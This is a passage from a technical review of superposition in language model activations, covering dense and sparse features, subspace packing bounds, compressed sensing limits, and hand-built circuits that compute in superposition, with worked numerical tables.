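Because log m is proportional to 1/k, tripling k cuts the largest dictionary to its cube root, for example from a million features to a hundred. The formula assumes that d is much larger than k · log k, which is a poor approximation here because 150 · log 150 is already about 750. A direct calculation with the Gaussian error estimate gives an even larger drop. If we set the threshold to miss one active feature per token on average and allow one false alarm per token, the dictionary can hold about 900,000 features when k = 50. When k = 150, just 13 inactive features produce a false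 alarm, so superposition is useless.

Li and colleagues also consider random content in the residual stream that the readings don't need, such as information about position, which is closer to the case of dense variables. If this content has total variance v², the required width grows by a factor of (k + v²)/k. For 100 variables of variance 1 and k = 50, the factor is 3, so the layer would need 6,912 dimensions instead of 2,304. If each variable had its own reserved dimension, the layer would need only 2,404.

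### Separating the dense part first

Most of the penalty comes from having to identify which features are active. Specifying which 50 of 100,000 features are active takes about 620 bits, and specifying 150 takes about 1,620. But if 100 of the 150 are on for every token, only the other 50 need to be identified. In the compressed-sensing formula, k · log(m/k) is 380 for k = 50 and 975 for k = 150. Treating the dense features separately gives 380 + 100 = 480, ignoring the constant that multiplies the sparse part.

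Statisticians use a similar idea in robust principal component analysis. The method splits a table of data into a low-rank part, whose rows all lie in a small subspace, and a sparse part with few non-zero entries. Here the rows would be tokens and the columns the d dimensions. Activations need a variant of the method, because they are sparse in terms of features rather than individual coordinates:

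a = Ug + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m

U is a d × K matrix whose columns span the dense subspace, and g holds K numbers that can vary freely on every token. Only the f's have to be sparse. An SAE built this way would have K linear units without a sparsity penalty alongside its ordinary latents. Each linear unit could take negative values, so pairs of opposite latents would no longer be needed to represent the dense part.

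The separation does little damage to the sparse features, because projecting out 100 dimensions removes only about 4% of the squared length of a random direction. Sun and colleagues used a rough version of this method in their retraining experiment, which removed the span of the dense latents.

Choosing K is difficult. If K is too small, some dense variables stay in the sparse part and raise its k. If it is too large, the subspace absorbs common sparse features or groups of features that usually occur together. As with dense latents, the method finds only the subspace, not the individual variables in it. Context-wide features don't belong in this subspace unless nearly every document has them, so the ones present on a token still count towards k.

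The number of dense latents gives a rough estimate of K in a real model. The 100 to 125 dense latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B would span 50 to 63 dimensions if they all came in opposite pairs, and up to 125 if none did. That is between 2% and 5% of the width. The true figure would be lower if some of these latents are noisy sums of sparse features, and higher if the SAE missed some dense variables.

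### Variance in trained models

Measuring how the variance is distributed might seem a more direct way to find the dense subspace. In the worked example with reserved dimensions, the 100 dense variables would hold two-thirds of the variance in 4% of the dimensions. One common measure is the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The λ's are the variances along the principal components. The ratio is 1 if one direction holds all the variance and d if all directions hold equal amounts. In the worked example it would be about 220, though reaching 90% of the variance would take about 1,640 components.

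*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports the ratio for six models on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In the middle layers of three Qwen models it was between 1.02 and 1.09, so nearly all the variance lay along one direction. That direction is not a dense feature in the sense used here. Delisle and Tan traced such directions to a few tokens with massive activations, and their measurements on Pythia-160M show how the concentration comes and goes with depth. The share of variance along the first component was:

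| Position in the network | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5% | 4–5% |
| Layer 1 | 21% | 4–5% |
| Layer 3 | 93% | 4–5% |
| Layer 8 | 87% | 4–5% |
| Layer 10 | 45% | 4–5% |
| Layer 11 | 64% | 4% |
| After the final normalization | 6% | 4% |

Normalization gives every token's vector about the same length, so a few very long vectors no longer dominate the total. The drop from 64% to 6% suggests that most of the concentration came from those tokens rather than from a signal present everywhere.

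Scaling every vector to length 1 before measuring is therefore a better test for dense variables. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) did this for six models with widths of around 5,000 and found that 30 components held 40% to 90% of the variance. Those figures probably overstate the dense subspace's share in any single layer. The paper pooled activations from all layers, so differences between layers count as variance, and its prompts all presented a task through examples, a narrow sample of text.

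Models also differ in the layers where their variance is most concentrated. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts the components needed to reach 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance at different depths. BERT, Gemma and Llama models follow similar patterns, while the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models show the opposite trend. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses the same kind of count, with a threshold such as 98%, to track how many dimensions a network uses during training. These counts are easier to interpret when no single token dominates the total variance.

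A direction can also have high variance without later layers using it. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, deleting the eight directions with the most variance changed the output by 0.12 nats (a unit of information), a fifth of the effect of deleting random directions. Deleting eight directions chosen for their influence on the output changed it by 6.0 nats on average. Defining U by variance could therefore reserve dimensions for directions that matter little and miss variables that later layers need.

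Large dense components make the residual stream vector longer, and normalization divides the whole vector by a measure of its length. The interference formula leaves this effect out. Vompa points out that normalization shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the factor is about the same on every token, larger weights in the next layer can compensate. With 50 sparse features and 100 dense variables of variance 1, the length varies by only about 5% between tokens.

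One dense variable with a standard deviation of 10 has the same total variance as those 100 variables but a very different effect on the vector's length, which is 7.1 when the variable is 0 and 21.2 when it is two standard deviations from 0. At the greater length, a sparse feature of value 1 produces a reading only a third as large as when the dense variable is 0, so a neuron with a fixed threshold may miss the feature. This happens even if the dense variable has a dimension to itself. The dense latent with the largest effect on output entropy in Gemma 2 2B appears to work this way.

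## Counting multidimensional features in a space of fixed width

An always-on variable takes up about one dimension, or a few if it lies along a curve. Sparse features can share dimensions, so no fixed number of dimensions belongs to each, and researchers instead ask how many features fit in the space. When each feature has several dimensions, the answer depends first on what researchers count.

### Five counts of one curve

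A person listing the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably count the number of characters in the current line as one feature. Other ways of counting give very different numbers of features for the curve that represents this character count.

| Unit | Count | What the count depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 1 | what a person would name |
| Dimensions | 6 | the cutoff of 95% of the variance |
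| Dictionary features | 10 | the size and sparsity of the dictionary |
| Values | 150 | the longest line in the test data |
| Bits | about 3 | the range of values and the reading error |

The number of bits comes from a short calculation. If all counts from 1 to 150 are equally likely, knowing the count exactly is worth log₂ 150 = 7.23 bits. A linear probe on Haiku has a typical error of about five characters. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the uncertainty that remains after reading the probe is

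log₂(σ√(2πe)) = log₂(5 × 4.13) = 4.37 bits

The probe therefore supplies 7.23 − 4.37 = 2.86 bits, about as much as a choice among seven equally likely positions. The activation may hold more than a linear probe can extract, so this is a minimum. Either halving the error or doubling the range would add one bit.

A model with 1,000 curves like this one would have 1,000 features by one of these counts and 10,000 by another, and the curves would span 6,000 dimensions if none of their subspaces overlapped.

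The residual stream as a whole also has a limited capacity in bits, but this is a weak constraint. Shi and colleagues point out that a finite number of dimensions limits the number of distinguishable messages only if precision is also limited. If every coordinate lies between −R and R, and distinguishable values must be at least r apart, then d coordinates can hold at most d · log₂(1 + 2R/r) bits. With 16 distinguishable levels per coordinate, the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B hold 9,216 bits. Identifying which 50 of 100,000 features are active takes about 620 bits, and storing the value of each in three bits adds 150, for a total of less than a tenth of the stream's capacity. The tighter limits are on how much of this information a later layer can extract, which depends on how the features are arranged.

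### Packing subspaces

Each multidimensional feature occupies a subspace, so the question is how many subspaces fit in d dimensions with little overlap. Engels and colleagues call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if the dot product of any unit vector from one with any unit vector from the other is at most δ in absolute value. For one-dimensional features, this is the usual limit on the overlap between two directions.

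Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such subspaces can grow exponentially with d. The proof starts from unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps are at most some smaller number η. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random projections, there can be e^(Cdη²) of them, where C is a constant. The proof then groups these vectors into sets of b, each of which spans one subspace.

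Two bundles can overlap by more than η, because a unit vector y in a bundle's subspace can mix all b of its vectors:

y = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_b v_b

The v's are nearly perpendicular, so the squares of the z's add up to at most 1/(1 − ηb). Their absolute values then add up to at most √(b/(1 − ηb)). The dot product of two such vectors from different bundles is at most η times the product of these two sums, or ηb/(1 − ηb). To keep this below δ, it is enough to choose η = δ/(b(1 + δ)). Since 1 + δ is at most 2, the number of subspaces is at least

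(1/b) · e^(Cdδ²/(4b²))

The count is still exponential in d, but the exponent contains d divided by b².

For the upper bound, they note that each subspace contains many nearly perpendicular vectors of its own, and that vectors from different subspaces are nearly perpendicular by assumption. All these vectors together cannot outnumber the nearly perpendicular vectors that fit in d dimensions. This leaves at most

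e^(C(d − b)δ² log(1/δ))

subspaces. (The theorem prints a different exponent, but this is the one that the proof derives.)

For six-dimensional features, the exponent of the lower bound is 36 times smaller than it would be for single directions, while the upper bound hardly changes. Engels and colleagues point out the large gap between the bounds and argue that if the lower bound were close to the truth, training would strongly favor fitting each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

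Random subspaces offer a way to test the lower bound. Choose b perpendicular axes in each of two random subspaces, and put the b² dot products between the two sets of axes into a table. Each entry has a typical size of 1/√d. The largest overlap between the subspaces is the largest singular value of this table, which is about 2√(b/d) when b is much smaller than d. Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, use a theorem on random matrices which implies that the chance of exceeding this value by more than s is at most about e^(−ds²/2). Among G subspaces there are about G²/2 pairs, so about

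e^(d(δ − 2√(b/d))²/4)

random subspaces can stay within the tolerance δ. The table compares the two estimates for a width of 2,304 and a tolerance of 0.5, with C = 1/4, the value that the same kind of argument gives for random vectors.

| Dimensions per feature | Perpendicular subspaces | Bundles of nearly perpendicular vectors | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,152 | 4.4 million | at least 10⁴⁸ |
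| 3 | 768 | 410 | at least 10⁴⁵ |
| 6 | 384 | 1 | at least 10³⁹ |

For three or six dimensions, the bundles do worse than perpendicular subspaces. The lower bound is very loose because the proof covers the worst case, where all b² overlaps between two bundles are as large as possible and have the same sign. In random subspaces, the overlaps mostly cancel. Once the tolerance is well above 2√(b/d), which is 0.10 for six dimensions, the number of subspaces grows exponentially with d itself. Packing alone is therefore little reason for a network to compress its features into fewer dimensions.

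### Recovering the active blocks

Packing compares subspaces two at a time, but an activation is a sum of values from many of them. Fel and colleagues note that k active blocks of b dimensions can be linearly independent only if kb ≤ d. This limits how many features can be active at once, but not the total number of features.

Eldar and Mishali studied how to recover such sums from a limited number of measurements. In their model, a signal is a sum of vectors from k of G possible subspaces, and the decoder does not know which k. Each choice of k subspaces gives a larger subspace of kb dimensions, so the possible signals form a union of subspaces. In a network, the measurements are the d coordinates of the activation.

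It helps to know that the active directions come in groups, as one of their examples shows. Take six directions in four dimensions, up to sign and length:

- (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 1), which span the first plane
- (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which span the second
- (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 1, 1), which span the third

If any two directions can be active, the point (1, 3, 3, 1) is ambiguous, because it equals both (1, 2, 3, 1) + (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 1, 1) + 2(0, 0, 1, 0). If only one plane is active at a time, every nonzero point is unambiguous, because any two of the planes share only zero.

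In general, the activation determines the blocks and their values if and only if no non-zero combination of 2k blocks adds up to zero. Otherwise, one could split such a combination into two different sets of k blocks that produce the same activation. This requires at least 2kb dimensions, or 200 for 50 active planes.

For stable recovery, the random projection into d dimensions must also roughly preserve the length of every combination of 2k blocks. The chance of failure on any one combination of blocks falls exponentially with the width. The width therefore has to make up for the number of possible combinations, whose logarithm is about k log(G/k), and for the kb dimensions within each combination. The total is on the order of

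kb + k log(G/k)

*Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008) gives the same formula and compares it with kb · log(G/k), the width for kb active coordinates that can be anywhere. Suppose 50 blocks out of 100,000 are active, so that log(G/k) = 7.6:

| Dimensions per block | With block structure | Without block structure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 + 380 = 480 | 760 |
| 6 | 300 + 380 = 680 | 2,280 |

As in the description-length comparison, identifying each block once instead of every coordinate separately saves dimensions. Each further coordinate in a block then takes up only about one dimension.

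These formulas leave out a constant factor that matters a great deal here. Eldar and Mishali propose a decoder that picks, from all the combinations of blocks that reproduce the activation, the one whose blocks have the smallest total length. It recovers the true blocks exactly if the projection changes the squared length of every combination of 2k blocks by less than about 41%. They also quote a theorem with explicit constants for how wide a random projection must be. For 50 active planes out of 100,000, it requires about 18,000 dimensions, eight times the width of Gemma 2 2B.

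In experiments, recovery has worked with far fewer measurements. In one test in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, a signal of 4,096 numbers had six active blocks of 64, or 384 non-zero values. A block-based algorithm recovered it from 960 measurements, about 2.4 times what the formula gives without its constant. The ordinary algorithm produced false non-zero values and shrank the real ones. At the same ratio, the 50 planes would need about 1,150 dimensions, half of Gemma's width, although one successful test is weak evidence for the constant.

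### Curves inside the subspaces

Block sparsity measures a curve by the dimension of its whole subspace, so it treats the character count as six-dimensional even though a single number fixes the position on the curve. Theorems on random projections of manifolds (smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents) take the manifold's own dimension into account.

*New Analysis of Manifold Embeddings and Signal Recovery from Compressive Measurements* (Eftekhari and Wakin, 2013) illustrates the idea with a bell-shaped pulse sampled at 1,024 points. As the pulse moves, its samples trace a curve in 1,024 dimensions. Multiplying the samples by a random matrix reduced them to three numbers, and pulses at different positions still mapped to different points. Someone who knows the shape of the pulse can therefore work out its position from those three numbers.

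Their theorem gives a width at which a random projection changes no distance between two points on the manifold by more than a fraction ε. Leaving aside a term for the chance of failure, the width is

(18/ε²) · (24q + 2q log(√q/(τε²)) + log(2V²))

Here q is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the manifold, which is 1 for a curve. V is the manifold's volume, or its length if it is a curve. τ is the largest radius at which a tube around the manifold does not run into itself, so it is small if the manifold bends sharply or comes back close to itself. For a circle, τ is the radius and V is the circumference. The formula does not include the dimension of the original space or of the subspace containing the curve. The width grows in proportion to q but only logarithmically with length and curvature.

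The constants are again very large. For a curve 20 times as long as its τ and a permitted error of one third, the formula gives about 5,700 dimensions, but a curve that lies in a six-dimensional subspace needs only six dimensions to keep all its distances exactly.

Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, examined how loose such bounds are. An earlier bound had constants of around 3,000 and was hard to test because its quantities were difficult to compute. They derived approximate bounds more than two orders of magnitude tighter for randomly generated smooth manifolds, whose geometry they could calculate.

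Even the standard bound for a flat subspace, which they use along the way, is loose. For a six-dimensional subspace, an error of one third and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 3,900 dimensions. But by the theorem on random matrices that Eldar and Mishali use, a random projection to M dimensions typically changes lengths in such a subspace by up to a fraction √(6/M), which is one third at M = 54. The bound is loose because its proof covers the subspace with a fine grid of points and adds up their chances of failure as though neighbouring points never failed together.

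The manifold theorems suggest that a network could store curves in fewer dimensions than it would need for the blocks that contain them. A sum of one point from each of 50 curves has only 50 degrees of freedom, even if the curves span 300 dimensions. But to exploit this, the decoder needs a description of the curves and has to search them for the point that best matches the measurements. Eftekhari and Wakin analyse how accurate such a search is and mostly leave aside how to do it efficiently.

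### What one layer can read

A transformer layer applies fixed linear maps and a simple nonlinearity to the residual stream; it does not search over blocks or curves. The compressed-sensing and manifold results therefore describe what a researcher who can run an optimisation on the activation could in principle recover from it. They do not establish that the next layer can read the same features.

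For a purely linear reader that must cope with every possible input, the packing results become relevant, but with a much stricter tolerance. If the values in each block have a length of at most 1, the safe limit for a permitted error of ε is the one that Garg and colleagues use for single directions, an overlap below ε/k. For ε = 0.5 and k = 50 this is 0.01, whereas random planes in 2,304 dimensions already overlap by about 0.06. The 10⁴⁸ planes in the earlier table overlap by up to 0.5, so two active ones could produce an error as large as the signal. Putting the stricter tolerance into the estimate for random subspaces gives a sufficient width on the order of

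k²(b + log G)/ε²

This is roughly k times the width for compressed sensing, the same penalty as for scalar features.

A layer of neurons can handle more active features if it only has to work on typical inputs. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analyse the readout ReLU(WᵀWx + b) from the toy models, where x lists n features that are each 0 or 1 and b is a bias. The readout succeeds when its non-zero outputs are exactly the features that are on. If each feature is on at random, and the feature directions overlap little and fill the space evenly, it succeeds with high probability for up to about d/log n active features. If it has to work for every combination of active features, the limit falls to about √d for the most evenly spread directions and about √(d/log n) for random ones.

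For 100,000 features in 2,304 dimensions, these limits are roughly 200, 48 and 14, ignoring constants. Fifty active features are therefore feasible on typical inputs but not in the worst case.

Their theorems cover only yes-or-no scalars, but a Gaussian estimate can extend the idea to multidimensional features. The estimate assumes that 50 features are active on each token, each with a value of length 1, and that their subspaces are random. Each feature has neurons that point at successive places along its curve or surface, and it counts as present if any of them exceeds a threshold. The table shows how many features 2,304 dimensions can hold if one miss and one false alarm are allowed per token, as in the earlier estimate for scalar features.

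| Possible values of each feature | Number of features |
|---|---|
| One point on a line | about 900,000 |
| A circle in two dimensions | about 100,000 |
| A curve through six dimensions | about 50,000 |
| A whole sphere in six dimensions | about 6,000 |

The curve in the third row combines three circles of equal radius that make one, two and three turns, as in the earlier example of the character count. For a closed curve of length L and a threshold of t standard deviations, the chance that interference causes a false alarm somewhere on the curve is about (L/2π) · e^(−t²/2). The three-turn curve is 2.2 times as long as the circle, so about half as many such features fit. A sphere in six dimensions has far more places where a false alarm can occur than either curve. The counts for all the multidimensional features are optimistic, because they assume enough neurons to cover every possible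 value.

For a network that reads in this way, the number of dimensions a feature spans matters less than how much of that space its values fill. The last two rows also differ by a factor of eight, so counting subspaces would give a badly wrong result for curves.

As with scalar features, the number active at once matters even more, because the count depends exponentially on d/k:

| Active planes per token | Planes that fit in 2,304 dimensions |
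|---|---|
| 25 | about 4 × 10¹³ |
| 50 | about 100,000 |
| 100 | about 30, fewer than are active |

The compressed-sensing formula is similarly sensitive to its constant factor. For 50 active planes, solving it for G gives about 7 × 10²⁰ if the constant is 1 and about 68,000 if it is 5. With uncertainty this large, no single feature count is reliable. Any estimate should come with the unit, the number active at once, the permitted error and the kind of reader, because a modest change in any of these can change the answer by orders of magnitude.

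Researchers do not know k precisely enough for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that 200 to 250 active latents suit layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If that many features were equally strong and pointed in random directions, a single layer could not reliably pick them out. The model works, so presumably most active features are weak, their directions are far from random, or later layers need only a few of them at a time.

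## Computing with dense and multidimensional variables

A network stores variables so that later layers can compute with them. The theorems about this computation assume binary features, only a few of which are active at once. A single layer is enough to show what goes wrong when one of the variables is dense.

### How one layer computes many ANDs

Suppose a layer with 10,000 neurons has to compute the logical AND of every pair among 1,000 yes-or-no inputs. With one neuron per pair, it would need 499,500 neurons. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so its output is

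ReLU(s − 1)

where s is the number of its inputs that are on. The output stays at zero until at least two are on. Suppose each neuron reads any given input with probability 5%. About 25 neurons then read both members of a given pair, and a later layer estimates the pair's AND by averaging those 25 outputs. If five inputs are on in total, there are three cases:

- Both members of the pair are on. All 25 neurons output at least 1, and the three other active inputs add a little, so the average is 1.15.
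- One member is on. A neuron responds only if it also reads one of the other four active inputs, and the average is 0.20.
- Neither is on. A neuron has to read two of the five active inputs, and the average is 0.02.

A threshold of 0.7 separates the first case from the others. With N neurons and k active inputs, the error is at most on the order of k²/√N when one member is on and k³/N when neither is, ignoring logarithmic factors.

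The construction is weak when a neuron reads exactly one active input. The neuron's total is then exactly 0, its firing threshold, so even a small positive addition produces an output.

### A dense signal that the neurons should ignore

Now add a dense variable to the residual stream. If a neuron's weights overlap with the variable's direction, its value shifts the neuron's total on every token, which amounts to moving the threshold. If the shift is the same for all neurons, the average readings become:

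| Shift | Both on | One on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| +0.5 | 1.65 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| +1 | 2.15 | 1.20 | 0.25 |

If the shift can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, no fixed threshold can separate pairs with one member on from pairs with both on, because the first can have a value of 0.70 and the second a value of 0.65. At a shift of +1 the neurons compute something close to an OR, and at −1 they hardly respond.

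Shifts that differ randomly between neurons do less harm because they partly cancel in the average. But a neuron that is just about to fire passes on positive shifts and blocks negative ones, which raises the average. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reading for a pair with one member on rises from 0.20 to 0.36.

The fix is the same as for storage. If the network removes the component in the dense subspace from each neuron's weights, the neurons work as before in the remaining d − K dimensions.

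Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions are needed if the overlap is left in place. Each AND in their model has its own threshold unit, so their result is about the width of the stored vector, not the number of neurons. With a dictionary of k⁴ features, reading the features takes about 18k log k dimensions, and computing all pairwise ANDs directly takes about 50k log k. The AND needs more dimensions because its threshold has to separate the two weakest active readings from the strongest active reading plus the strongest inactive one. Random dense content that the units don't use increases both widths by the same factor as it does for storage. It also moves the best threshold, so a threshold set for the sparse features alone would be wrong.

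### When the dense variable is an input

Removing the overlap does not help if the neurons need the dense variable. For example, a model may have to combine the current position in a line with any of thousands of sparse features.

Let g be a dense variable between 0 and 1, and f a sparse yes-or-no feature. ReLU(g + f − 1) equals g when f is on and 0 when it is off. This computation uses the same shift that ruins the ANDs of sparse pairs. Suppose all 10,000 neurons read g with weight 1 and also read their random subsets of sparse features. With five sparse features on, the average output of the roughly 500 neurons that read f is about g + 0.2 if f is on and at most 0.25 if it is off. The layer can combine g with all 1,000 features, but the same neurons can no longer compute the ANDs of sparse pairs. In this scheme, a second dense variable needs its own group of neurons.

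The theorems by Hänni and colleagues do not cover a continuous g. Dense yes-or-no variables would count among the k active inputs, and the deep circuits in the theorems need a width that grows with k², as in the worst-case bounds on storage.

Adler and Shavit's construction handles an input differently depending on its *feature influence*, the number of outputs it affects. If an input affects few outputs, the construction gives each output its own random set of neurons and sends both of the output's inputs there. An input that affects many outputs would spread over too many neurons this way, so it gets a single random set that all its outputs share. A position variable that combines with every sparse feature has the greatest possible influence. The construction also needs a special gate to detect when two influential inputs are on together, because their interference would otherwise be catastrophic.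 With several dense inputs, at least two would be on together on most tokens.

Their main theorem allows two active inputs, so it covers one always-on yes-or-no variable combined with one sparse feature. The required resources grow exponentially with the number of active inputs, so ten more always-on inputs would multiply them by more than 1,000. Their lower bound carries over more easily because it depends only on the number of possible tasks. If the outputs are the ANDs of one dense variable with m features, in an arbitrary order, the weights still need about m log m bits.

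Combining dense variables with each other is even harder. Adler and Shavit note that a single layer that computed pairwise ANDs with substantially fewer neurons than outputs, without assuming sparsity, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture from complexity theory concerns how quickly a computer can find two perpendicular vectors among many. If it holds, ANDs between dense variables need almost one neuron each.

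Errors also pass from one layer to the next. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the two ways of controlling them, the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues and the thresholds that Adler and Shavit apply after every stage. Both work because the correct value is known to be 0 or 1. A continuous position has no such set of values to round to, so its errors remain.

### Packing whole networks into one

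In 2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a theory of computation more general than single logic gates. In it, one large network does the work of T small networks, or circuits, provided that only z of them are active on any input. Each circuit gets a random subspace of the large network's residual stream, and several neurons of the large network represent each of the circuit's neurons. Averaging these neurons limits the error when another active circuit disturbs a few of them. According to the theory, the large network needs about z times as many parameters as all the circuits together, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of circuits it can hold would therefore grow with its number of weights, not its number of neurons.

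That conclusion still holds, but the post has carried a correction since August 2025 because its error estimate was right only for a single layer. A circuit's weights stay in the network when the circuit is inactive, so the small amount of noise each inactive circuit picks up passes through its weights to the circuits that share its neurons. If T circuits each have n neurons per layer and the large network has N, unchecked noise grows by a factor of about √(Tn/N) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network.

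The corrected construction stops the noise with the flat part of the ReLU. It requires an inactive circuit to have zero activations and to turn any small disturbance into exactly zero. Noise can then pass only through the few neurons that active circuits keep active. The construction also assigns neurons more carefully. Each neuron of a circuit gets S neurons in the large network, and no two neurons of the same circuit share any of them. Any two circuits share at most one neuron for each neuron that they embed. The assignment changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other.

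In an inactive circuit, the typical error is then about √(zn/N) and does not build up. In an active circuit at layer l, from the second layer on, it is about

√((l − 1) · z · T · n²/N²)

The number of circuits that fit, if all of them have to work on every input, is on the order of

N²/(z²n²)

ignoring logarithms. For 1,000 neurons and circuits four neurons wide, 250 circuits fit without sharing. The formula gives 62,500 with one circuit active, 2,500 with five active, and only 100 with 25 active.

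The dominant error first appears in the second layer, so a one-layer toy model cannot show it. The analysis also suggests that each circuit should use only a small share of the neurons, because a connection that carries signal also carries noise.

Evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained small networks on the all-pairs AND task, and they learned dense circuits, in which the answer comes from a weighted sum over many neurons. The readout weights looked similar when the first layer stayed frozen at random values. Shi and colleagues describe a 50-neuron network trained to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. The network had only one layer, so noise between layers cannot explain this pattern.

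### Rotating a vector only when its circuit is on

Researchers then set a network's weights by hand to test the corrected construction. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector x of length 1 by its own fixed angle, five times in a row. This is the closest test so far of computing with multidimensional features in superposition.

A plain rotation doesn't meet the requirement for inactive circuits, because it turns a small disturbance into an equally large one at a different angle. The researchers therefore gave each circuit an *on-indicator* α, which is 1 when the circuit is on and 0 when it is off. If R is the rotation matrix, each coordinate of the new vector is

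x′ = ReLU(Rx + 2α − 1) − α

When α = 1, the formula adds 1 to each coordinate, which makes both non-negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Subtracting α then removes the added 1. When α = 0, x is 0 and the ReLU's input is −1, so a disturbance smaller than 1 has no effect.

The indicator passes through a step function on its way to the next layer:

α′ = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This gives 0 for any α up to 0.25 and 1 for any α of 0.75 or more, so it removes errors smaller than 0.25. The circuit uses two neurons for the indicator and two for the vector. This separation of presence from value resembles the weekday cone in GPT-2.

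The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits, using six neurons to represent each circuit neuron. Together, the circuits had 2.2 times as many neurons as the network. The assignment method could not place more than 557 circuits, and a counting argument limits any method to 2,075. The original construction assumed that different circuits have uncorrelated weights, but the indicators all use the same weights, so the researchers embedded the average weights separately and balanced them to make the interference average to zero.

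The baseline is a guess of zero, which has an error of 1. The table counts the rotations before the error reached that level.

| Active circuits | Rotations with a better average than guessing | Rotations where every circuit beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

A second active circuit does so much harm because of its effect on the indicators. An inactive circuit that shares a neuron with one active circuit gets an indicator of 1/6 instead of 0, and the step function removes the error. If it shares neurons with two active circuits, the indicator is 1/3, which is above the limit of 0.25. When two randomly chosen circuits are active, this happens to about ten of the others. These circuits begin to switch on, which opens more neurons, lets in more noise and switches on further circuits. The researchers call this a "seizure".

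The theory mostly predicted the error well while it was small, but greatly underestimated it after that. For one active circuit, the formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, when the network was actually doing no better than guessing. According to the researchers, the predictions hold when T(n/N)² is below 0.004. In this network that means at most 250 circuits, which would fit without any sharing. If the same limit holds for larger networks, 10,000 neurons could run 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as without sharing.

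The experiment therefore shows that the method works for a few layers, but not that a network of this size gains much from it. Extra layers could clean up the indicators, which have only two correct values, but the angles would first have to be restricted to a fixed set of values. The researchers suspect that language models need fewer independent circuits than their abilities suggest. For example, every stored fact whose answer is "Paris" could use the same neurons.

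### What an always-on circuit costs

An always-on circuit counts towards z on every input, and its neurons are always active, so they always let noise through. The network could instead set aside n neurons for each always-on circuit and share only the rest among the sparse circuits. The table compares these two options for 1,000 neurons, circuits four neurons wide and five active sparse circuits. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so the values are meaningful only relative to each other.

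| Always-on circuits | Sparse circuits if always-on ones share neurons | Sparse circuits if they have their own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 625 | 2,401 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,116 |

As with storage, computing with dense variables takes fewer resources if they have their own space than if they share it. An always-on circuit with its own neurons also doesn't need an indicator to show that it is active, so it could be smaller.

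This stops working when the sparse circuits need the always-on value. Suppose each of the 557 circuits has to rotate the same dense vector, such as the position on a circle, by its own angle. Each neuron in the large network serves about 13 circuits, and those circuits' weights still apply when the circuits are off. On every token, the neuron therefore receives the sum of about 13 differently rotated copies of the vector. This sum is typically about 2.6 in size, but an inactive neuron can absorb only 1.

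Counting weights leads to the same conclusion. A dense variable with b coordinates connects to the N neurons through bN weights. If the T circuits all use the variable in different ways, they need bnT weights. The bN weights are enough only if nT is at most N, in which case there is no superposition.

The network could avoid this by using two layers. The first would copy the dense vector into the circuits that are on, using the formula for x′ with no rotation, so every neuron can read the vector with the same weight. The second would rotate the copies, which are now ordinary sparse values. This needs an extra layer and puts z copies of the same vector into the network at once. This extension of the construction is worked out but still needs a test like the one for rotations.

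The constructions above don't include attention. Attention heads offer another way to compute with these variables, because they directly multiply two vectors from the residual stream. Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the character count with the line width in this way.

### The missing theorem

No theorem in this literature covers sparse, dense and curved variables together. The existing results on computation each cover part of the problem:

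| Result | Sparse variables | Dense variables | Values in several dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | yes-or-no features | only as part of k | no |
| Adler and Shavit | yes-or-no features | only as part of v | no |
| Li and colleagues | yes-or-no features | only if the gates ignore them | no |
| Corrected packing of circuits | whole circuits | only as part of z | yes, inside a circuit |

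The result in the last row is supported by error estimates and an experiment, not a full proof. The most recent papers don't fill this gap. In August 2026, Ivanitskiy and colleagues assumed that an activation is a sum of at most k feature directions with non-negative weights, and mentioned higher-dimensional features only in passing. In September, Shi and colleagues listed among their open questions how much width a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity needs, even for ordinary sparse features. In October, Li and colleagues left open how reliably several layers work together.

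A theorem for the general case could start from an activation that is a dense part Ug plus a few active blocks, as in the additive models for storage. It would need a gap between "on" and "off", such as a minimum length for active values or a separate indicator, because no threshold can distinguish a very weak value from noise. It would also need an assumption about how the variables occur together, since real features are not independent.

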